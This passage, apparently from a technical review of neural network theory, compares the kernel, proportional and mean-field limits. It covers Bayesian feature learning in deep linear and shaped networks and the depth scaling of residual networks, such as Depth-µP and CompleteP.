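The middle column of the table covers critically initialized or shaped networks without residual connections. "Order 1" means that a change does not vanish as the network grows.

| | Kernel regime | Proportional limit, s = 0 | Mean-field regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed as n grows | Depth L | Ratio L/n | Depth L |
| Output divided by | √n | √n | n |
| Is the limiting kernel random? | No | Yes | No |
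| What moves in training | Output: order 1. Each activation: order 1/√n. Feature kernel: order 1/n | Output, activations and both kernels: order 1, shown for the first step | Output, activations and both kernels: order 1, at any fixed number of steps |
| Why it moves | Many tiny changes add up in the output, but not in the feature kernel | Small changes build up over the layers, because the backward pass reuses the forward weights | The small output multiplier forces the weights to move further |
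| Equations for the limit | Regression with a fixed NTK | Stochastic differential equations over depth, before training and for the first step | Equations for the distribution of a neuron in each layer, at every step |

The last row is where the mean-field regime has the clearest advantage. Yang and Hu proved that at infinite width the neurons of a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, not only before training but after any fixed number of steps. Suppose a network with two hidden layers trains on one example per step at a learning rate of 1. A typical neuron of the second layer then has the signal

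h₂(t) = G(t) + R(t) − Σ_{u<t} r_u g₂(u) · mean[φ(h₁(u)) φ(h₁(t))]

at step t. G is Gaussian, and its covariance between two steps is the first layer's feature kernel between those steps. R corrects for the reuse of weights in the backward pass. The sum collects all earlier weight updates, where r_u is the error at step u and g₂(u) is the gradient at the neuron, scaled to be of order one.

The average over neurons is deterministic at infinite width, so the output and both kernels are too, even though they change. Each step depends on all earlier ones, so the calculation gets longer with every step.

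The reuse of weights matters in both regimes that learn representations, but for different reasons. In the mean-field regime, the first step already moves the activations by an order-one amount along the backward signal, so R matters after a single layer. At s = 0, the correction matters only after a number of layers proportional to n.

The mean-field column also assumes fixed depth. Adding layers to a plain network at s = 1 makes γ grow without bound. For residual networks, *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* describes versions of µP for scaling depth that preserve feature learning at infinite depth.

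### Do hidden layers stay still in the kernel regime?

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to define feature learning but agree that it requires at least a change in the hidden activations, which the kernel regime lacks. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) dispute that last point in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, arguing that a hidden layer as a whole keeps moving at infinite width even though no single neuron does. They also question whether "lazy" is the right word for this regime.

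Researchers trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on part of text8, a collection of Wikipedia text, and measured how far the last hidden layer moved from its initial state.

| | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved by the whole layer | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest change in one neuron | 0.096 | 0.138 |
| Distance divided by √n | 0.049 | 0.061 |

The last row follows from the first. The existing theory predicts a distance that does not vanish. If each of n neurons moves by about 1/√n, the squared distances add up to about 1 at any width. But the initial activation vector has a length of order √n, so the movement becomes negligible in comparison as n grows.

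The measurements also do not fit the kernel regime well. The distance should have stayed the same when the width tripled, but it more than doubled, and even the largest change in a single neuron increased. This is evidence against the claim, which St-Arnaud and colleagues accept, that individual changes vanish. Two widths are too few to show why, but the learning rate may have been too large for the kernel regime.

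They also prove that the inner product between two inputs' activations changes during training, even at infinite width. This result depends on not dividing the inner product by the width n. At a width of 10,000, the undivided inner product is of order 10,000, and training changes it by an amount of order 1. Dividing by n gives the feature kernel, whose change is of order 1/n and vanishes as the width grows. The theorem is therefore compatible with the one by Yang and Hu. The paper also considers networks whose last hidden layer has finite width while all earlier layers are infinitely wide. Features can change in such a network, but it is outside the kernel regime, which requires every hidden layer to widen.

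The paper also objects that Yang and Hu relied on networks without a nonlinearity. This is true of their Word2Vec experiment, but their dichotomy covers tanh and a smoothed ReLU. Adding ReLU layers also doesn't give the initial features any information about language. If each word has its own input coordinate, every pair of different words has an inner product of zero. By the infinite-width formula, one ReLU layer gives all these pairs the same correlation, 1/π ≈ 0.32, so the kernel cannot distinguish related words from unrelated ones.

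St-Arnaud and colleagues ask how a network could generalize without extracting any features. Training changes the hidden weights even in the kernel regime. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the NTK includes the contribution of these weights, which makes it richer than the kernel of a network that trains only its output layer. Such a kernel, though fixed, can still predict well on new data if it suits the task.

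The challenge leaves every entry in the comparison of regimes unchanged, but it shows that the first column should not be read to mean that hidden layers stay fixed in the kernel regime. They move by a total distance of order 1. The regimes still differ greatly by this measure, since the total squared distance is of order 1 in the kernel regime and of order n in the other two.

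## Bayesian networks with many data points

At a fixed ratio of depth to width, the theory of gradient training so far covers only the first step. Bayesian inference instead calculates how probable every possible setting of the weights is given the training examples, without following a path from one setting to another. Theorists can then calculate what a fully trained network predicts, even when the number of training examples P is large. The result depends mainly on LP/n, the *effective depth with data*.

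### Prior, posterior and evidence

The *prior* is a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive, usually the same Gaussian distribution that programmers use for initialization. Training data turn it into the *posterior*:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · exp(−(β/2) Σₚ (f(xₚ) − yₚ)²)

Weights θ that fit the examples poorly become less probable. The inverse temperature is β, and 1/β is the variance of the assumed noise in the targets. In the zero-temperature limit, as β goes to infinity, only networks that fit every example exactly remain. The prediction at a new input is a distribution with a mean and a variance.

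Averaging the exponential factor over the prior gives the *model evidence*. Up to a constant, this is the probability that an architecture and its prior assign to the observed targets. Comparing the evidence for two depths is a way to choose between them without a test set.

The posterior doesn't depend on a learning rate or a number of steps, so studying it avoids the difficulty of tracking weights that become more dependent on each other with every step. However, it is less closely related to how networks are trained in practice. Gradient descent with a penalty on large weights and the right amount of added noise samples from the posterior if it runs long enough, but ordinary training stops much earlier and may produce a network that is not typical of the posterior.

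### Why only the last feature kernel matters

For fixed hidden weights, as before, the outputs are jointly Gaussian with the last layer's feature kernel Φ as their covariance. Squared loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, so averaging over the output weights leaves an expression in which the hidden weights appear only through Φ. This reduction, which Hanin and Jiang use, shows how the data change the probability of each possible kernel:

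posterior(Φ) ∝ prior(Φ) · det(Φ + I/β)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ yᵀ(Φ + I/β)⁻¹y)

In the two data factors, Φ is the P × P table for the training inputs, y is the list of targets and I is the identity matrix.

At infinite width, with depth and P fixed, the prior allows only one kernel, so the data cannot reweight kernels and Bayesian inference is an ordinary kernel method. If k is the vector of kernel entries between a new input x and the training inputs, the prediction has mean kᵀ(Φ + I/β)⁻¹y and variance Φ(x, x) − kᵀ(Φ + I/β)⁻¹k. The targets y affect the mean but not the kernel.

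If the kernel is random, conditioning on the data raises the probability of kernels that make the observed targets more likely. The logarithm of the data factor grows with the number of examples P, so many examples can shift the kernel considerably even if it varies very little between random networks.

### Deep linear networks adjust one number

In a linear network with one output, we can work out this shift by hand. The weights above the first layer combine into a single vector a. Given a, the outputs are Gaussian with covariance zΦ₀, because the first layer's weights are Gaussian. Here z = |a|², and Φ₀ holds the inner products of the inputs divided by n₀. The scale z follows the same log-normal law as the forward signal, so ln z has mean −L/n and variance 2L/n.

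Now add the data at zero temperature. Let

S = yᵀΦ₀⁻¹y/P,

which is the average squared target when the inputs are perpendicular and have |x|² = n₀. A value of 3 means that the squared targets are three times as large as the prior expects. Multiplying the log-normal prior by the data factor, and writing u = ln z and τ = LP/n, gives a posterior for u proportional to

exp(−(P/2) · [u²/(2τ) + u + S e^(−u)]),

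up to terms that matter less as P grows. The first term comes from the prior and the other two from the data. The whole bracket is multiplied by P, so for large P the posterior concentrates where the bracket is smallest. Setting its slope to zero and substituting u = τt gives

S = (1 + t) e^(τt), and z = e^(τt).

Depth, width and the amount of data enter only through τ.

Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, proved this equation for the limit in which L, P and n all grow with LP/n fixed, while L/n and P/n go to zero. They derived it from an exact formula for the evidence and the predictions at any depth, widths and dataset size. The formula uses Meijer G-functions, a family of special functions that includes the density of a product of chi-squared variables. The formula assumes zero temperature and a single output. It is interesting only when there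 are fewer examples than input dimensions, because otherwise the data determine a linear function completely.

One example is a network with 100 layers of width 10,000 and data with S = 3. Its depth-to-width ratio is 0.01, so before training z varies by only about 14% around 1.

| Training examples P | LP/n | Scale z after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.85 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.73 |

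With 100 examples, z ends more than four prior standard deviations above its starting value. With one hidden layer and the same 100 examples, LP/n is 0.01 and the network's scale rises only to 1.02. At a given S, doubling the depth has the same effect as doubling the dataset.

Hanin and Zlokapa also give a heuristic explanation for the ratio LP/n. A product of L random n × n matrices shrinks all but roughly n/L directions almost to zero. LP/n is therefore roughly the number of examples, P, divided by the number of directions that the prior leaves available.

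### What infinite depth achieves

As LP/n grows, z approaches S, which is also the scale that maximizes the evidence. A shallow network can reach S only if its weight variance is tuned to the data. With L hidden layers and weight variance σ²/n, the product σ^(2(L+1)) must equal S, so a network with one hidden layer needs σ² = √3 ≈ 1.73 in the example. Hanin and Zlokapa proved that a very deep network makes the same predictions with σ² = 1, a *data-agnostic* prior, meaning one chosen without looking at the data. This includes networks with any fixed positive L/n, when P grows in proportion to n.

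This follows from the log-normal prior on z. When L/n is fixed, the spread of ln z stays finite however large the network is, so a growing dataset determines z completely. If L/n goes to zero fast enough, the prior is too narrow for the data to override.

Evidence also favours depth here. Raising LP/n from zero to infinity increases the log evidence by (P/2)(S − 1 − ln S), which is about 45 for 100 examples with S = 3. When P grows in proportion to n, the evidence is highest at a particular ratio L/n, which under the log-normal law is √(1 + (ln S)²) − 1, or 0.49 for S = 3. Doubling the depth from there lowers the evidence by only about 15%. A network of fixed depth has exponentially lower evidence as the width grows, unless its prior already has the right scale.

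The gain is narrower than Hanin and Zlokapa suggest when they call the result optimal extrapolation and describe LP/n as controlling feature learning. At zero temperature, the mean prediction at every depth is the linear function that fits the data with the smallest weights, so it is zero for any input perpendicular to all the training inputs. The network learns only how far its predictions should spread in directions that the data do not cover, and it does this by adjusting one number.

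### Several outputs and convolutions

A network with D outputs can adjust more than a single scale z. Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning in Finite-Width Bayesian Deep Linear Networks*, showed that its outputs are exactly a mixture of Gaussians at any finite width larger than D. The scale z becomes a random D × D matrix Q, built from one random matrix per layer, and the covariance between output i at x and output j at x′ is Qᵢⱼ Φ₀(x, x′). For 10 outputs and 1,000 examples, the calculation therefore needs 10 × 10 matrices instead of a random 1,000 × 1,000 feature kernel.

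At infinite width and fixed depth, Q is the identity, so the outputs are independent. Bassetti, Ladelli and Rotondo (2024), in *Proportional infinite-width infinite-depth limit for deep linear neural networks*, proved that at a fixed L/n the mixture does not collapse to a single Gaussian and the outputs remain dependent. The posterior can then give more weight to matrices Q that match how the targets vary together. At zero temperature Q still cancels from the mean prediction, so this reweighting too affects only the variances and the correlations between outputs.

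Convolutional networks differ because their random matrices have a row and a column for each input position. Bassetti and colleagues describe the effect as a change in the kernel's shape. If some positions gain weight relative to others, the order of input pairs by kernel value can change, which cannot happen when the whole kernel is multiplied by a single scale.

### Weakly nonlinear networks

The hand calculation relies on the outputs being linear in the first layer's weights. To go further, Hanin and Zlokapa (2024), in *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks*, used the shaped activation

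φ(h) = h + ψh³/(3L),

whose effect over all layers stays finite. They expanded in powers of 1/n, at what they call a physics level of rigor, and worked out the first correction.

When the width is much larger than both L and P, the result is a kernel method whose features are the inputs themselves, rescaled:

x_ψ = (1 − 2ψ|x|²/n₀)^(−1/2) · x/√n₀

The nonlinearity changes the length of each input but not its direction. For an input with |x|² = n₀, the length is multiplied by 0.71 if ψ = −1/2 and becomes infinite if ψ = +1/2, which is the explosion that some smooth activations cause. The formula places the inputs on a sphere if ψ is negative and on a hyperbola if ψ is positive.

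The first correction depends on how strongly the inputs are correlated. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the rescaled inputs. If no small group of directions dominates, so that tr(Σ²) is much smaller than (tr Σ)², different inputs are nearly perpendicular. The posterior is then that of a deep linear network applied to x_ψ. Correlated data can bring in a genuinely nonlinear correction. For a family of such datasets at zero temperature, the features become

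x_ψ · (1 + C · (LP/n) · x_ψᵀΣx_ψ),

where C depends on ψ. Inputs along the directions in which the data vary most are rescaled differently from the others, and this also shifts the mean prediction, which never happens in a single-output linear network at zero temperature.

Hanin and Zlokapa derived the formula for data whose variance along the j-th direction falls like j^(−α), with α above 1, and whose targets lie along the k-th direction. More depth then raises the evidence at first order only if α is below 2 and k is much smaller than P^(1/α), where P is the number of examples. With α = 1.5 and 1,000 examples, k must be much smaller than 100. Depth therefore helps when the targets follow one of the data's stronger directions and the variance is not concentrated in too few directions. In linear networks, more depth always raises the evidence.

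### Shaped networks and the order of the limits

Hanin and Jiang made the nonlinear theory rigorous and extended it to leaky ReLUs and general smooth activations. They start from the covariance equation for shaped networks. To average over the output weights, they need only the distribution of vᵀΦv for each fixed vector v. A single random number therefore replaces the whole kernel, although that number's drift still depends on the kernel's other entries.

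Hanin and Jiang first keep the number of examples P fixed while depth L and width n grow together with L/n = τ/P, and then take P to infinity at fixed τ = LP/n. For any given dataset this is a proportional limit, but the ratio shrinks as the dataset grows. At τ = 1, for example, L/n is 0.01 for 100 examples and 0.001 for 1,000. The theorem for linear networks at a fixed L/n with P proportional to n covers a different case, where τ is infinite. Hanin and Jiang prove that the network's predictions and evidence converge in the first limit at any positive temperature. They expect that the order of the limits doesn't matter, but they do not prove it.

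The shaping must follow the same scaling, because with only τn/P layers, each layer has to be more nonlinear for the total effect not to vanish. Hanin and Jiang therefore divide the activation's departure from linearity by √(n/(cP)), where c sets the strength of the nonlinearity, instead of by a multiple of √n.

For general τ the equation has no known solution, so they compute the first-order change around τ = 0. This change is the sum of the correction for a deep linear network and c times the effect of the activation function at infinite width.

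### When the evidence favours depth

This sum gives a simple test of whether more depth raises the evidence. For a shaped leaky ReLU with slope constants c₊ and c₋, perpendicular inputs with |x|² = n₀ and zero temperature, the condition is

¼(m − 1)² + (c/4π)(c₊ − c₋)² (M − m) ≥ 0,

where m is the average squared target and M is the squared sum of the targets divided by P. The first part is never negative and reflects the network's ability to adjust its scale. The second can have either sign, because a leaky ReLU makes all inputs more alike, which suits targets that tend to share a sign.

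With 100 examples whose targets are +1 or −1, m = 1 and the first part is zero. If the targets are evenly split, M = 0 and depth lowers the evidence. With 60 positive and 40 negative targets, the sum is 20 and M = 4, so depth raises the evidence. The balance point is a 55–45 split, about as uneven as 100 coin tosses typically are. If the targets are instead +2 and −2 in equal numbers, the first part is 2.25 and depth raises the evidence unless c(c₊ − c₋)² exceeds about 7.

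For tanh, if the inputs are perpendicular and have |x|² = ρn₀, the condition becomes

¼(m/ρ − 1)² + c(ρ − 1)(1 − m/ρ) ≥ 0.

Shaped tanh layers move the size of the signal towards 1. With ρ = 2 and m = 4, the best-fitting kernel has size 4, so these layers move the kernel away from the best fit, and depth lowers the evidence once c is above 1/4. In both cases the activation raises the evidence when it moves the kernel closer to one that fits the targets. These conditions describe only the start of the curve, at small LP/n. They concern evidence, and the depths could rank differently on a test set.

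### A kernel that depends on the data

At zero temperature and to first order in τ, Hanin and Jiang find that the predictions equal those of a kernel method whose features depend on the training data. Split the infinite-width features of an input into a part that is a combination of the training inputs' features and a part perpendicular to them all. The first part stays the same, and the second is multiplied by

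1 + ½(S − 1)τ.

With S = 3 and τ = 0.1, the perpendicular part grows by 10% and the variance of the predictions grows by about 20%. The exact equation for linear networks gave 17%, so the first-order formula is close. The mean prediction is the same as that of the infinite-width kernel.

This result is compatible with the shift in the mean that Hanin and Zlokapa found, because the two papers make different assumptions. Hanin and Jiang assume that the data vary by comparable amounts in all directions, and for such data Hanin and Zlokapa also find no additional shift. Hanin and Jiang also take the total nonlinearity to be proportional to τ, so any interaction between the nonlinearity and the random fluctuations is of order τ² and drops out. Whether the data-dependent kernel changes the mean therefore depends on whether the inputs are correlated and whether the nonlinearity stays strong as τ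 becomes small.

Judged by its predictions, then, the shaped network learns little more than a scale at this order. But the equivalent kernel only reproduces the predictions and is not the network's own feature kernel. The covariance equation gives the average of the real one. To first order in the fluctuations, the data factor favours kernels that differ from Φ in the direction of yyᵀ − Φ. Multiplying by the covariances of the prior yields, at zero temperature and small LP/n,

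average of Φ_L after training ≈ Φ + (L/n)(yyᵀ − Φ),

where Φ is the kernel without fluctuations. For two inputs with targets +1 and a similarity of 0.3, the entry rises by 0.7 L/n. If their targets have opposite signs, it falls by 1.3 L/n. Inputs with the same label thus become more alike and inputs with different labels less so.

This is representation learning in the strict sense, because at a fixed L/n and a fixed number of examples, the shift does not vanish as the network grows, and the labels determine its direction. When P grows at a fixed LP/n, each entry in the table shifts by only τ/P, which goes to zero. But the shifts are coordinated across the whole table and add up to a change of LP/n along the direction of the labels.

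The same formula explains why, at this order and at zero temperature, the change does not affect the mean prediction. The kernel entry between a new input x and training example p shifts by (L/n)(μyₚ − Φ(x, xₚ)), where μ is the mean prediction without the change. This moves the new input towards the examples whose labels agree with μ, so the representation becomes better organized around the labels, but solving the kernel regression with the new entries gives μ again.

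### Fixed depth with data in proportion to width

LP/n can also stay positive without any growth in depth, if P grows in proportion to n. Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, analysed this limit for networks with one hidden layer and activations such as tanh. At zero temperature their formula for the feature kernel is

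Φ − Φ/n + yyᵀ/(zn),

with a scale z that again depends on the data. For small P/n and targets of the expected size, z is close to 1 and this is the formula above with L = 1.

Each entry changes by order 1/n, as in the kernel regime. Corti and colleagues therefore measured a collective quantity, the squared distance between the average activations of two classes. With perpendicular inputs of size 1 and targets of ±1, this squared distance is 4n/P before training and 4n/P + 4 afterwards. The relative change is P/n, which equals LP/n for one hidden layer, so the squared distance doubles when there are as many examples as neurons.

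They tested their theory on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles. As the temperature rose, the distance between the classes first increased and then decreased. The peak became more pronounced as P/n grew and nearly disappeared when the labels were random, so it depends on the structure of the task. The first-layer weights, which are independent under the prior, also became correlated, by an amount roughly proportional to P/n.

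The size of the effect depends on the data. If inputs within each class already resemble each other, the distance before training can be much larger than in the perpendicular case, making the added 4 a small fraction of it. Corti and colleagues note that real datasets need not scale as random ones do, though the added term still produced a clear peak at the sizes they studied.

As in the deep networks, the predictions show little of this. The mean prediction still comes from the original kernel multiplied by a scale, which has the same effect as changing the temperature. Corti and colleagues conclude that feature learning has to be measured inside these networks. Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025) describe a more general limitation in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*. They studied networks of any fixed depth whose widths, input dimension and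 number of examples all grow in proportion, with data generated by a random network of the same architecture. Even optimal Bayesian learning is then equivalent to inference in a generalized linear model, which applies a fixed and possibly noisy function to a weighted sum of the inputs. For such data, networks with hidden layers predict no better than the simpler model until the number of examples grows faster than the width.

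## Residual networks, where the ratio can drop out of the limit

A plain network replaces the whole signal at every layer. Most deep networks in practical use, including transformers, are *residual* networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to a running signal:

hₗ₊₁ = a hₗ + b · blockₗ(hₗ)

The first term is the *skip connection*, through which the signal bypasses the block. The number a is usually 1, and b is the *branch multiplier*. Here L is the number of blocks, and n is the width of the running signal.

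If b keeps a constant size as the network grows, an untrained residual network stays random at a fixed ratio L/n, like a plain network. If b shrinks like 1/√L or faster, the randomness vanishes at any ratio. Such a network can still learn representations, but doesn't need a fixed L/n to do so.

### How the multiplier controls the random errors

Suppose each block is a single table of Gaussian weights, Wₗhₗ/√n. One block then multiplies the squared signal by

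a² + 2ab ξ/√n + b² χ²ₙ/n,

where ξ is a standard Gaussian. The middle term is the overlap between the old signal and the block's output, which has a random sign. The factor has mean a² + b², and its variance relative to the squared mean is

(4a²b² + 2b⁴) / (n(a² + b²)²).

With a = 0 and b = 1, each block adds 2/n to the log-variance, as in the plain linear network. With a = b = 1/√2, each block adds 1.5/n, so the total over L blocks is 1.5L/n, which still depends on the ratio L/n. With a = 1 and b = 1/√L, each block adds only about 4/(nL), so the total is about 4/n.

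The table gives the standard deviation of the logarithm of the squared signal when depth equals width.

| | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| a = b = 1/√2 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| a = 1, b = 1/√L | 0.20 | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| a = 1, b = 1/L | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 |

The multiplier also controls the average size of the signal. With a = b = 1, the mean squared signal doubles at every block, so it grows by a factor of about 10³⁰ over 100 blocks. With b = 1/√L, it grows by a factor of (1 + 1/L)ᴸ, which never exceeds e ≈ 2.72.

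### Constant multipliers keep the ratio

Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, found that the output of a ReLU network with constant a and b and a fixed depth-to-width ratio is approximately a Gaussian vector multiplied by a log-normal random number. ReLU changes the 2b⁴ in the variance formula to 5b⁴, which gives a log-variance of 2.25L/n for a = b = 1/√2.

An ordinary residual network has more variation than this because the skip connection carries much of the signal's direction from one block to the next. The same neurons therefore tend to stay active, which correlates the random errors of nearby blocks. Accounting for these correlations with the paper's formula raises the log-variance to about 5.4L/n, slightly more than the 5L/n of a plain ReLU network, so a skip connection with constant multipliers doesn't make the signal's size more predictable.

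The skip connection also leaves slightly fewer than half of the ReLUs active, an effect that Li and colleagues call hypoactivation. The signal's direction takes larger random steps when the active part of the signal is large, so it spends less time in those states. The shortfall is of order 1/n per block and adds up to order L/n.

Because of these effects, the theorem has to assume that the direction of the signal is close to uniformly random in a precise sense. Simulations support this assumption, but nobody had proved it. To avoid it, the paper also analyses a "balanced" network that randomly flips the sign of each neuron's input to the ReLU. This removes the correlations between blocks and brings the log-variance back to 2.25L/n. When L = n, the randomness multiplies the mean square of the squared output by about 250 in the ordinary network and by about 10 in the balanced one.

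### Commuting limits at initialization

With b = 1/√L the order of the limits stops mattering. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* proves this for untrained ReLU networks with a weight variance of 1/n. As n and L both go to infinity, at any relative rate, each neuron becomes Gaussian and different neurons become independent. The kernel of inner products converges to the solution of a deterministic differential equation, with an error of at most

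C (1/√n + 1/√L).

Here, correlations follow the shaped leaky ReLU equation without its random term, so a particular pair of inputs has the same final correlation in every large network, whatever the depth-to-width ratio.

In 10,000 random draws with a width and depth of 500, the last layer's neurons closely followed a Gaussian distribution in the residual network but had heavy tails in the plain one. The residual network doesn't need to be as deep as the bound implies to come close to the limit. At infinite width, the variance of a neuron grows by a factor of (1 + 1/(2L))ᴸ over L blocks, which is 1.61 for five blocks and 1.65 in the limit of infinite depth.

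### Commuting limits after training starts

The proof at initialization relies on independent weights in different blocks, and a single gradient step makes them dependent. Zhang and Hayou dealt with this for linear residual networks that combine b = 1/√L with µP scaling across width. They fixed the input and output weights and trained the blocks on one example with input x and target y. After one step of plain gradient descent, the output converges in probability to

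η y e |x|²/n₀,

along every path on which n and L go to infinity. With η = 0.1, y = 1 and |x|² = n₀, almost every large network therefore gives an output close to 0.27.

The mean squared output, by contrast, goes to infinity with depth at every fixed width. The proof uses rare initializations in which one weight in every block is unusually large. The signal and the gradients then grow exponentially with depth, so one gradient step makes every block exponentially large, and the output is a product of L such blocks. Such an initialization has probability roughly e^(−L²/(8n)), but its squared output after the step is roughly e^(L²/n), so these networks dominate the average.

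Gradient clipping, which programmers often use to stabilize training, removes the problem. If a cap limits the total size of each update over all blocks, the root-mean-square difference between the output and its deterministic limit is at most

C (n^(−1/2) + L^(−1/2))

after any fixed number of steps. The constant depends on the number of steps but not on n or L. The power of n is the best possible, because the random output before training already has size 1/√n. The power of L probably isn't, since the measured error fell roughly like 1/L.

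Zhang and Hayou also trained networks at five fixed ratios, from n = 20L to L = 2n, on a synthetic regression task and on HIGGS, a particle-physics classification dataset. The outputs at different ratios approached each other as the networks grew. The same happened in smaller tests of ten steps with ReLU, tanh and three other activations, which the theorem does not cover.

### How the feature kernel moves without the ratio

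These theorems alone do not establish representation learning, because a network with a frozen kernel could also have an output that converges to a deterministic limit. But the equations behind the theorems also determine the feature kernel, which changes during training.

Take the linear network with one example and |x|² = n₀. Before the step, the last feature-kernel entry Φ_L(x, x) is e in the limit. The step changes the last layer by a vector Δh, the sum of small pushes from all blocks. Since the random output weights set the direction of the pushes and are independent of the signal, Δh is almost perpendicular to h_L. The kernel entry therefore grows by |Δh|²/n. Averaging over the weights for every pair of blocks and adding up the results gives

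Φ_L(x, x) = e → e + (5/3) e² η² y².

With η = 1/e and y = 1, one step moves the output from 0 to 1 and the kernel entry from 2.72 to 4.38. Neither n nor L appears in the result. With several training examples, the entry for inputs x and x′ changes in proportion to

(Σₚ yₚ x·xₚ)(Σₚ yₚ x′·xₚ),

so the labels determine which inputs become more alike. This is the same pattern that Bhandarkar and Hanin found at fixed depth. It is representation learning in the strict sense, and it comes from the mean-field scaling of the output and the learning rate.

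The depth scaling keeps this movement the same size as blocks are added. *Tensor Programs VI* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) named the rule *Depth-µP*. The rule multiplies each branch's output by a factor of order 1/√L and sets the learning rate so that each block's weights also change by order 1/√L. For plain gradient descent, the µP learning rate needs no adjustment for depth, while for Adam it must shrink like 1/√L.

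In a network with 100 blocks, each untrained block changes the signal by about 0.1 in a random direction, so the 100 changes add up to about √100 × 0.1 = 1. A training step changes each block's weights by about 0.1, and the multiplier of 0.1 reduces the effect on the signal to about 0.01. These 100 effects are in the same direction, so they add up to about 100 × 0.01 = 1.

Yang and colleagues classified the alternatives for one-layer blocks by taking width to infinity first and then depth. They scaled the multiplier as L^(−α) and the weight change as L^(−γ).

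- If α is below 1/2, the untrained signal explodes.
- If α + γ is below 1, training explodes. If it is above 1, training changes nothing in the limit.
- If α + γ = 1 and α is above 1/2 but at most 1, training is stable, but neighbouring blocks end up with nearly the same features.

They chose α = γ = 1/2 because it is the only remaining option that keeps neighbouring blocks different, a property they call *feature diversity*. The feature kernel also moves at α = 1, so its movement alone doesn't explain their choice.

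### The role of weight reuse

In the plain proportional limit, the feature kernel moves because the backward pass reuses the forward weights. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* examines the same reuse in residual networks with one-layer blocks under Depth-µP. Before training, using an independent copy of the weights in the backward pass changes the distribution of each gradient entry by at most order 1/n in mean square. This bound holds at every depth, so the effect no longer accumulates with L/n.

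After a gradient step, however, the reuse has an effect even at infinite width. The paper puts this effect at order 1/L² per block, or 1/L in total, and concludes that it is negligible in deep networks. Its limiting equations therefore use independent backward weights.

This count is too low, because the formula includes only the coupling between neighbouring blocks. The update of any block passes forward through all later blocks, whose weights helped to determine that update. There are L(L − 1)/2 such pairs, each with a contribution of order 1/L², so the total is of order one. The linear network confirms this:

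| After one step | With reuse | With independent backward weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output | e ηy | (e − 1) ηy |
| Growth of the feature kernel | (5/3) e² η²y² | 2e η²y² |

Without reuse, the output moves 37% less and the kernel 56% less. The first entry in the table is the limit that Zhang and Hayou proved, so the equations with independent weights cannot be right for linear networks. Reuse amplifies representation learning in a residual network, but the kernel would move even without reuse.

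The paper's experiments compared training with and without reuse in width-128 networks on CIFAR-10. Under Depth-µP, the two loss curves were close even at moderate depth, whereas in plain networks they stayed apart. This doesn't rule out an order-one coupling, because a coupling that mostly enlarges the updates acts like a higher learning rate and may change the loss only slightly.

### Blocks with several layers

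Transformers and standard image-recognition networks have more than one layer in each block. Yang and colleagues found that the best learning rate for such blocks still shifts with depth with a multiplier of 1/√L. They argued that no choice of exponents can fix this without losing feature diversity. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) disputed this argument and proposed *CompleteP*, which uses a multiplier of 1/L.

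Their argument starts from a block with two weights,

h → h + L^(−α) W₂W₁h,

where training changes each weight by an amount of order L^(α−1). Multiplying out (W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) gives terms with one change and a term with both. After the multiplier, the former are of order 1/L, as they should be, and the latter is of order L^(α−2). The ratio of the two is L^(α−1). With α = 1/2 and 100 blocks, the joint term is therefore only about a tenth as large as the others, and it vanishes as depth grows. Each block then responds almost linearly to changes in its own weights, so its layers no longer learn together. Only α = 1 keeps both kinds of term.

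Dey and colleagues call blocks with α below 1 "lazy", but in a different sense from the kernel regime. The feature kernel of the whole network changes by an order-one amount at α = 1/2 too, because many nearly linear changes add up.

The experiments on hyperparameter transfer are mixed. Bordelon and colleagues used the 1/√L factor to restore transfer across depth in convolutional residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs (passes through the data). They also found good transfer in networks with two convolutions per block and in vision transformers. But in the transformers the learning rate transferred even without the factor, so that test does not show that the factor was responsible.

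Dey and colleagues, who include several authors of that earlier paper, tested language models with 2 to 128 layers, each containing an attention block and a two-layer perceptron block. After training on 300 million tokens, only the 1/L multiplier kept the best learning rate and initial weight scale stable. They then trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters (not counting the embeddings) on 20 tokens per parameter, and measured the validation loss:

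| | L/n | µP | 1/√L | 1/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1,984, 32 layers | 0.016 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| Width 832, 179 layers | 0.215 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |

According to a scaling-law estimate, CompleteP needed 11.8% less compute than µP to reach the same loss in the first shape and 34.4% less in the second. Models using 1/√L did worse than those using µP alone. In longer training, at 200 tokens per parameter, 1/L was again the best of the three at every size and shape tested.

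This is good evidence for 1/L in deep language models, but it doesn't establish that lazy blocks cause the difference. Changing α also changes how much the untrained blocks contribute. With 1/L, their random contributions add up to only about 1/√L, so at the start of training the network passes its input through almost unchanged.

### How the error depends on shape

Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved that residual networks with two-layer blocks and a 1/L multiplier have a joint limit during training. Each of their blocks has its own hidden layer of M neurons, so the network has two widths, M inside the blocks and n for the running signal. After a fixed number of steps, the error is with high probability at most of order

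1/L + √(n/(LM)) + 1/√n.

The first term comes from treating the blocks as continuous time. The second comes from averaging over the LM random neurons in all the blocks, and the third from the finite width of the running signal. In the limit, the output is deterministic, and the neurons of the running signal behave like independent draws from one distribution that changes with depth and training.

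For n = 1,000 and M = 4,000, and leaving out the constants, the three terms are as follows.

| Blocks L | 1/L | √(n/(LM)) | 1/√n |
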